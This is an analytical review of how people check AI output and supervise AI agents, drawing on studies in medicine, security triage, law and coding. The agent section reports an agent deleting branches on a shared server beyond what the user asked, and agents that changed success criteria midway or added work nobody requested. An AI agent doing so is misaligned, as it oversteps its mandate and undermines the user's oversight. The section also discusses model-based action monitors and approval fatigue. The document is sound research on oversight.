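Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table supports this only weakly. Reasoning traces made people much more likely to accept right answers and only slightly more likely to accept wrong ones. The 25 participants in each condition judged four wrong answers each, so a gap of six percentage points amounts to about six judgements and could easily be chance. Even with the best explanations, people were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for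 guessing.

Giving people evidence they can inspect looks more promising. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers using a full document, passages retrieved from it, or an AI explanation. Those with the passages did about as well as those with the full document, and were faster. Those with AI explanations were also fast, but they relied on the explanations too much and were less accurate. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that linked a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of its analysis. The citations made correct claims seem more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, than they seemed with no explanation.

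Results are mixed on whether explanations cause harm. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could also see evidence, and they often used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

Citations can also mislead if a source seems to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Before giving a final answer, they rated whether each source supported what the AI had written. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

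When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who found no supporting source kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported the AI kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the source ratings were not randomly assigned, so a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources generously. Still, physicians had good reason to take a supporting source seriously, which makes the exceptions hard to catch. When most raters saw support in at least one source, the AI was right on 93% of questions, compared with 66% otherwise.

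A more basic limitation of confidence figures is that they don't show which answers are wrong. If an AI is right on 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain, one in five of those answers is wrong, but all of them carry the same figure. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Palod and colleagues, displaying confidence brought people's trust into line with the AI's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Language models also tend to overstate their confidence when asked for it.

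*PaperTrail* (2026) reviews some more encouraging results, including a laboratory study in which highlighting the AI's confidence helped people catch errors. In another study, marking uncertainty word by word reduced over-reliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably help them choose when to rely on the AI. A confidence figure is probably most useful for deciding what to check first, but the person still needs something to check the output against.

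### Security analysts who start from a draft

Security operations centres are teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders. Their analysts review alerts, most of them harmless, and decide which need action. Many first used chatbots to help them read the raw evidence. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest share, 31%, was about understanding, analysing or writing computer commands. Newer tools gather the evidence themselves, propose a verdict and draft the report, so the analyst starts from the tool's interpretation.

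Banstola and colleagues, two of whom were working as analysts in a university's security centre, built a tool that drafts reports on security alerts. They compared its drafts with the reports that six other analysts filed on 108 alerts. The analysts kept some or all of the draft text in 91% of cases but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. In about a third of cases, they deleted the action it recommended.

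Much of the disagreement came from the tool's lack of local knowledge. It labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were caused by a kind of connection that looks suspicious in isolation but is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. Like the rarity of the disease in the clinic example, this was background information that the analysts had and the tool lacked. The tool also misinterpreted one alert that included a link to a known piece of malware as background. Its draft described that malware as though it were on the user's computer.

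The analysts also cared about where the evidence came from. At first the tool described its database search results in text, and the analysts were unwilling to rely on these descriptions, even though they were correct. One analyst repeated every search by hand. After the researchers added automatic screenshots of the search results, the analysts became much more willing to use the tool. The language model wrote the text but could not produce images, so it could not have made up a screenshot. This observation comes from one workplace, with only three alerts from before the change, and nobody independently checked whether the final verdicts were right.

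The analysts' edits could also create a problem for later readers of the reports. In 26 of the 108 cases, the analysts deleted the tool's statement of uncertainty. They may well have had good reasons to be certain, but a later reader could not tell that there had been any doubt.

A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of how a machine's verdict changes what analysts see. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 security analysts judged 25 emails each. Some analysts had the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the others worked without any AI. Bono changed some of the verdicts and reasons so that each analyst with the agent saw one false alarm and one phishing email that it appeared to have cleared.

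The analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the phishing emails it had wrongly cleared, while those without the agent missed 17%. The two groups did about equally badly on false alarms.

Agreeing with the agent was usually sensible, because Bono had told the analysts that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Analysts who saw the verdicts recognised 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared, compared with 65% for those who did not. Over a queue of 25 emails, that is about four more harmless emails judged correctly and an extra 0.3 phishing emails missed. The trial gave four points for recognising a phishing email and one for recognising a harmless one, so deferring to the agent gained more points than it lost. That four-to-one weighting may be far too low for a real company, where one phishing email can let an intruder in.

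Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it clears, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. This accounts for most of the trial's main reported gain, 6.5 times as many phishing emails found per minute of analysts' time. That figure applies to emails the agent judged correctly, and it falls to about three times with a less accurate agent and more phishing. But analysts working without AI caught 83% of the phishing emails that the agent would have wrongly closed. Analysts could interpret the evidence themselves, and seeing the agent's verdict first made them less likely to do so correctly.

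*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost et al., 2026) reports interviews with 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations. They had usually complained about false alarms, but as they handed more work to language models, they worried more about attacks going unnoticed because people relied on the AI. Most were happy to use the models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents.

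### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies are moving in the same direction, although most of the public evidence is officials' statements. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, apparently for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), Ellis expected "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* lists the co-workers' tasks as drafting assessments, verifying findings and identifying trends, while people still make the important decisions.

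Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that Ellis also said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to reconcile with having it draft assessments. Writing a first draft involves deciding which reports matter and how they fit together, and an analyst who starts from that draft has to notice what it left out.

Using AI for both drafting and verification also raises the problem of overlap. If an assistant drafts an assessment and then verifies it against the same material, its agreement adds little, just as the shadow the doctor saw added nothing to a flag based on the same X-ray. Intelligence analysts know a version of this problem as circular reporting, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from one source. For a useful second opinion, the analyst would need to go back to the original reports or bring in information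 the assistant never had, such as how reliable a particular informant has been.

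## Validating AI recommendations

Validating an AI recommendation means deciding whether to accept it. An intelligence analyst does this by checking the original reports before accepting an AI's draft, and a lawyer does it by reading the cases that a brief cites. Review can remove errors, but it can also add them, because reviewers sometimes overrule correct recommendations. Whether it helps on balance depends on how often the AI is wrong, how well the reviewer can tell, and how much time and effort checking takes.

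### Choosing, checking and deciding

Few reviewers have time to verify every statement in a long report, so they have to choose what to check. The best candidates are statements that are likely to be wrong or would do a lot of damage if they were. Potential damage is usually easier to judge than the likelihood of error, because a language model's wrong answers often read just like its right ones.

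Other AI models can be used to direct a reviewer's attention. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be small, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

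The reviewer also needs evidence that does not depend on the recommendation, and this independence is easy to lose in conversation with a chatbot. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a diagnosis the doctor suggests can reappear in the model's later answer as though the model had reached it independently. A doctor who takes that answer as confirmation is counting their own opinion twice. Doctors would avoid this by asking for the AI's answer before giving their own opinion.

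A reviewer can accept an AI's output, correct it or reject it. Correcting an output can take as much ability as doing the task, while recognising an error can take much less. For example, a manager may see that a sales forecast is impossible because it exceeds the size of the whole market, but be unable to produce a better one. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues note in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that a published list of design patterns for human review has no pattern in which the person aborts the task instead of correcting the output. Without the option to abort, the manager has to invent a forecast or let the bad one through.

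### Four kinds of check

Reviewers have four main ways to check an output, and each misses different errors.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Against a source | Looks up the cited case, guideline or record | Omissions, and mistakes in the source itself |
| Redoing the task | Works out an answer without looking at the AI's | Mistakes that the reviewer and the AI both make |
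| Testing the result | Runs the code, or tries the formula on known cases | Failures the test doesn't cover, and results that work but aren't what anyone wanted |
| Judging plausibility | Asks whether the output looks right | Errors that look like competent work |

The easiest way to check an AI recommendation is to judge whether it seems plausible, and this is often the only check people make. It works well for catching nonsense, but good language models now seldom produce nonsense. Redoing the task takes about as much work as doing it without the AI, and if the two answers differ, someone still has to find out which is wrong. Programmers can often test a result before anyone relies on it, but doctors and lawyers mostly can't, because the real test is what happens to the patient or client.

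Checking AI output against a source can take several forms. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common AI mistakes in legal writing to the checks that catch them. A database lookup exposes a case that doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision, catches a case that a higher court has overturned. None of these checks would reveal a needless concession to the other side, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or dropped good arguments from earlier filings.

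A 2025 letter from the Delaware Court of Chancery shows how confirming that a cited case exists can give false reassurance. A motion attributed a sentence to *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks* saying that a party cannot unilaterally stop discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. A lookup would have found the case, but the decision concerns a request for an arrest warrant and does not contain the sentence. The judge could not find the sentence in any other case either.

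### When review lowers the number of errors

A simple model shows when a reviewer does more good than harm. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and *F* the share of right outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. Assume that catching an error fixes it and that overriding a right output creates one. Review then lowers the number of errors only if:

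e × H > (1 − e) × F

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 8% of the right ones. The reviewer fixes 30 errors but introduces 76 new ones among the 950 right recommendations. Together with the 20 errors the reviewer misses, that leaves 96 wrong instead of 50.

This reviewer judges more than nine out of ten recommendations correctly, but right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides adds many errors. With this AI and this catch rate, *F* has to stay below about 3.2% (0.05 × 0.6 ÷ 0.95) for review to help.

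The limit gets stricter as the AI improves. If the AI were wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer could override up to 15% of its right answers before doing more harm than good. If it were wrong 1% of the time, the limit would be about 0.6%. A reviewer whose performance stays the same can therefore go from improving the results to making them worse as the AI improves.

A reviewer may spot an error and replace it with a different one, so *H* should count only the errors that end up fixed. Overriding a correct output is often harmless in writing, where an editor can replace one correct sentence with another. It does more damage in tasks with a single correct answer, such as many diagnoses.

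*H* and *F* also vary with the kind of check. Looking up a citation catches nearly all invented cases and, if the database is fairly complete, seldom casts doubt on a real one, so it is worth doing even when the AI rarely invents anything. Asking a tired colleague whether an argument "seems right" may not be worth doing when errors are that rare.

### What a check costs

Counting errors ignores the reviewer's time and treats all errors as equally bad. To include both, let *c* be the cost of one check, *L* the loss from a wrong output that gets through, and *S* the loss from spoiling a right one. On average, a check pays for itself if:

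e × H × L > c + (1 − e) × F × S

Suppose an AI system recommends paying 1,000 invoices, 50 of which are false. Each check costs $5 in staff time, and holding back a genuine invoice costs $200 in late fees and phone calls. The reviewer catches 60% of the false invoices and holds back 2% of the genuine ones. New suppliers sent 200 of the invoices, including 40 of the false ones. Established suppliers sent the other 800, including 10 false ones.

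The table shows how much the company gains or loses compared with paying everything unchecked.

| Loss from paying one false invoice | Check new suppliers only | Check everything |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$1,160 | −$8,200 |
| $200 | +$3,160 | −$2,800 |
| $5,000 | +$118,360 | +$141,200 |

If a false invoice costs less than about $68, the company should check nothing. If it costs more than about $1,190, the company should check everything, and in between it should check only invoices from new suppliers. Selective checking is worthwhile because the reviewer has some idea which invoices are likely to be false. If all the invoices looked equally risky, the company would do best to check all of them when a false invoice costs more than about $293, and none when it costs less. The same reasoning applies to approving an AI agent's commands, most of which are routine.

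Checking a random sample of an AI's outputs is mainly useful for estimating how common errors are, since most errors will fall outside the sample. A reviewer who checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing wrong can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs are wrong, provided they would have noticed any error. If they notice only 60% of errors, that limit rises to about 1.7%, so a reviewer who misses errors can make the AI look more accurate than it is.

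In practice, people seem to respond more to how hard an AI's output is to check than to what is at stake. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Deferring makes sense when the output is unimportant, but an answer that is hard to verify can also be dangerous to get wrong.

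### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can measure how many AI errors people catch by planting some in the recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan this way in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got versions with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of participants chose to use the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

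The physicians who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so some of that loss may come from missing out on good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. Bono's phishing trial did include such a group, and the agent's wrong verdicts clearly did harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result among 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell below its starting level when the AI support was wrong. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians cited in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and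 image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues gives figures that can be used directly in the model. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right or absent from dispute | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
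|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The second column gives *H*, and *F* is 100% minus the first column, which covers the correct suggestions. Inexperienced readers would fix about 2 of the 12 wrong suggestions and spoil about 6 of the 28 right ones, leaving more errors than the suggestions alone. Very experienced readers would fix between 5 and 6 and spoil 5, so the number of errors would stay about the same. Their checking would take expert time for little benefit, even though the simulated AI was wrong 30% of the time.

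Other work also suggests that training helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which the odds of automation bias were less than a tenth as high for those with more training. The sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

Planted errors are far more common in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. Frequent errors may make participants more suspicious, in which case they would catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work. Researchers also choose the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes.

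### Invented citations in court

In legal practice, people sometimes fail to catch AI errors that are easy to check. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected court decisions about such material in the database *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

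The number of new cases is now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

That may be right about invented cases, but the database can't show whether lawyers have become better at checking. If the AI invents fewer cases, the count will fall even if nobody checks more carefully. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database leaves out inventions lawyers caught before filing and those nobody noticed. Courts also have a harder time spotting real cases that don't support the argument than invented ones.

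Users still need to check the output of specialised legal tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents. Newer tools may hallucinate less often.

The Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* shows how people can miss an error despite several chances to catch it. In January 2026 the plaintiffs filed a brief that the Court of Chancery said contained "fictitious citations, fabricated quotations, and hallucinated legal propositions". Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes how this happened. The firm had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He or she used an AI search tool to help draft the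 arguments, left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without personally checking the authorities.

The opposing lawyers found the errors. The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases said. Somebody had fixed the most visible problem without going back to the decisions. The court later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

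Judges are supposed to provide another check, but they can fail in the same way. Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as AI users in one Georgia case, in which the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order. A Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

When someone doesn't check an AI's output, the work of dealing with its errors often falls to others. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a lawyer who had to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for time spent dealing with AI fabrications. In another case, reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a lawyer had to pay the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Without such orders, a lawyer who doesn't check saves all the time checking would take and bears only part of the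 loss. FDLI's *Park v. Kim* explains that a US appeals court has said lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on.

Scientists also fail to check whether the references AI gives them exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Journals and preprint servers caught only a fraction of them. Software can look up references, which made an audit of this size possible, so the invented ones got through mostly because nobody checked.

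### When the AI is better than the reviewer

Human review is well suited to catching invented citations, because anyone can look up a case, however good the AI is at law. It is much less clear that a person should check an AI's judgement when the AI's judgement is better than their own.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Combining them improved performance where people alone outperformed the AI, and reduced it where the AI alone did better.

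Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so it lags behind current models. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, with small human audits. "Combination" covers many arrangements besides a person reviewing an AI's answer.

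The trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 scored higher when it worked alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested two workflows with 70 clinicians, in which the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. Both workflows beat conventional resources, but according to the summary of the trial in *AI Consilium* (2026), the teams did not show a clear advantage over the AI alone.

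Defenders of human review reply that people and AI make mistakes on different cases, so even a weaker reviewer can catch some of a stronger system's errors. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues provides data to test this claim. The published counts for its 736 decisions imply the following split between the AI's answers and the physicians' answers before they saw the AI's.

| | Physician right at first | Physician wrong at first |
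|---|---|---|
| AI right | 473 | 171 |
| AI wrong | 48 | 44 |

The reply is correct that the AI and the physicians made different errors. The AI was wrong in 92 cases, and the physician was right in 48 of them. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 94% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the AI alone.

But the physicians didn't know when to trust the AI over themselves. After seeing its answers, they were right 82.6% of the time, better than before but worse than the AI. In the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer 31 times. They ended up with a wrong answer in 67 cases where the AI was right. Their final answers therefore included 128 errors, compared with the AI's 92. In terms of the model, *e* was 12.5%, *H* was about 34%, and *F* was about 10%, more than its limit, which was under 5%.

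The physicians' reasons for overruling the AI were sensible but not strong enough. In 75 decisions, only one of the two, the physician or the AI, was right at first, and the physician found no source supporting the AI. The AI was right in 50 of these decisions, so a missing source was a good reason to check the answer again but not enough to reject it.

These were multiple-choice questions, and the physicians had no information that the AI lacked. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question or order a test. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists became more accurate when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not use. The case for a human check is much stronger when the reviewer can bring in evidence the AI lacks than when both judge the same text.

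It also matters whether looking again can settle a disagreement. In the multicentre study of brain scans, the radiologists and the AI services each found the bleeds that the other missed. Once either flags a spot on a scan, a second radiologist can examine it. When the disagreement is over the best treatment, there may be nothing comparable to examine.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. They treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. Alternatively, the person and the AI can answer separately, with a further review only where they disagree. In Chanda and colleagues' study, exactly one of the two was right in 219 decisions, and the AI was right in 78% of those. A reviewer would have to pick the right answer in more than 78% of such disagreements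 to do better than always accepting the AI's answer.

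## Supervising AI agents

An AI agent may take many steps, and change something important, before anyone sees a result. Its supervisor therefore has to decide when to check its work as well as what to check for, whereas someone who validates a recommendation judges one output before using it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same program). The agent listed the branches on a shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A person reviewing the finished work would have found the mistake too late, and a person approving each step would have caught it only by noticing that the command covered more than the user had asked for.

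Most research on supervising agents is about programming, where people use them most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in a sample from the company's public API.

### Seven stages

Park and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervised the agents. The researchers used the diagrams and their observations to derive seven stages that rework Sheridan's cycle of planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

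| Stage | What the developer does | Closest stage in Sheridan's cycle | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the signs of success | Plan, plus the first round of teaching | Monitor or wait |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as it works | Monitor | Wait, review, or stop and plan again |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | None | Monitor or review |
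| Review | Compares the finished work with what they wanted | Part of monitoring | Teach, manual fix, update assets or a new plan |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Teaching after an intervention | Monitor or wait |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Intervene | Review |
| Update assets | Writes lessons into files that will guide the agent next time | Learn | A new plan |

Sheridan's supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands the machine could execute. A coding agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language, so the developer's plan is also the agent's first instruction. Developers often revise it several times, sometimes with an AI's help, before letting the agent start.

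Review became a separate stage because a plan never captures everything the developer wants. The agent guesses at what is missing, and one developer explained that these guesses show up only in the finished work. If something is wrong, the developer can give the agent new instructions or fix it by hand, which is often quicker for small changes. Either way, the developer reviews the work again until satisfied with it.

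In a slower feedback loop, review informs the next plan through the asset files. In Sheridan's cycle, the supervisor learns from experience. Here, developers write down some of what they learn for the agent, for example in a file listing its past mistakes. This can keep the agent from repeating an error, but the file helps developers understand the program only if they read it too.

The stages describe how these developers organised their work, and the study didn't test which habits led to better code. Park and colleagues also showed participants Sheridan's cycle before they drew their diagrams, which may have made the results resemble the cycle more closely.

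### Before, during and after the agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, sorted supervision by when it happens. They interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. They found four forms:

- **Control set beforehand.** The developer restricts what the agent may do before giving it a task, for instance by listing commands it must never run.
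- **Joint planning.** The developer and the agent agree on an approach and break the task into small pieces.
- **Live monitoring.** The developer watches the agent work and steps in if necessary.
- **Review afterwards.** The developer checks and corrects the result.

These developers rarely monitored agents live, although that is what people usually picture when they hear that a human is on the loop. When they did look, they mostly skimmed. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a task taking unusually long. Stepping in did not always help. One developer found that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

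Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers could skip live monitoring because they had already split the work into small tasks that finished quickly. That explanation fits less well now that agents run for hours, but the longer runs seem to have increased waiting rather than monitoring. Park and colleagues' participants, studied a year after Dhanorkar's, also left their agents running while they planned another task or watched YouTube.

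Developers' online discussions show a similar emphasis. In 30 Reddit threads, Park and colleagues marked 366 passages about review, 204 about planning and 73 about monitoring. People may write most about what they find difficult, so these counts don't measure time spent.

Many of the developers on Reddit put their effort into planning so that they would have less to check later. One listed the files an agent could change and what it must not touch. Another recommended writing a one-line definition of "done" before the agent starts, such as a particular test passing with no changes outside one file. Others had one agent review another's work, sometimes choosing models from different companies because they expected them to miss different problems.

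### How supervision changes with experience

People approve fewer of an agent's steps individually as they gain experience with it, but they interrupt it more. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

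The company sees this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop approving every action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that they watch more closely. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Users also interrupted for different reasons, supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases and responding to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning. Nobody measured how many mistakes either group caught.

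The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Such questions can alert a supervisor to decisions that need their input, although Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

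People seem to supervise individual steps least on the most complex tasks. In the data from the public interface, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. A model inferred these figures from isolated actions, so they don't capture any later review. The pattern still makes sense, because approving every step of a task with hundreds of steps would require hundreds of approvals.

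### The approval experiment

For a long time, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. After many routine requests, users can start to pay less attention to them, a problem called approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get their own task done, and every refusal delays that task.

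Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of whether people notice a dangerous permission request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to do a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

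The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which uses a language model to check an agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts imply this split:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers rarely caught commands that the software check missed, although catching such misses is the usual argument for a human backup. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both the testers and the check to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, instead of the 937 that the check stopped alone.

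The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But unless the planted command's position was random, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through fastest from the start.

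Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands. They may have been approving by habit from the first request, or not have understood what the commands would do. Shorter sessions or more breaks would not solve either problem.

The experiment has serious limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if people let it run longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted, and a developer at work might be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many real mistakes. Each person saw only one planted command, and the published results don't include how often testers refused safe commands.

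These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work. But the gap is so large that the comparison would probably hold even after a large correction. Developers who refused dangerous commands four times as often as the testers would still refuse only about 54% of them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

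### Plans and single commands

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission requests and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most commands are safe, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. Rejecting a plan often just means asking for another draft, as the developers in Park and colleagues' study did until they were satisfied. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't show that people pay attention to plans and not to commands. In this research, no one has planted a dangerous plan to see how many people would notice it.

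Even so, there are good reasons to expect people to review plans better than commands. There are far fewer plans, and they arrive before the work starts, when the person is still thinking about the goal. Plans are also about what the person wants, which the person knows better than the agent does. To review a command, the person has to work out its technical effect, often from a single line.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports involving agents and files, and found that prompts with too little information for users contributed to 31 of the incidents. In one example from the paper, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common kind of approval request, a raw command on one line, is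 also the least informative.

A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. The 97% approval rate is not proof that the agent is safe.

An agent may not follow the plan a person has approved. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated a good plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. Developers on Reddit reported that some agents changed the criteria for success partway through or added work nobody had requested. Approving a plan is useful only if someone also compares the result with it.

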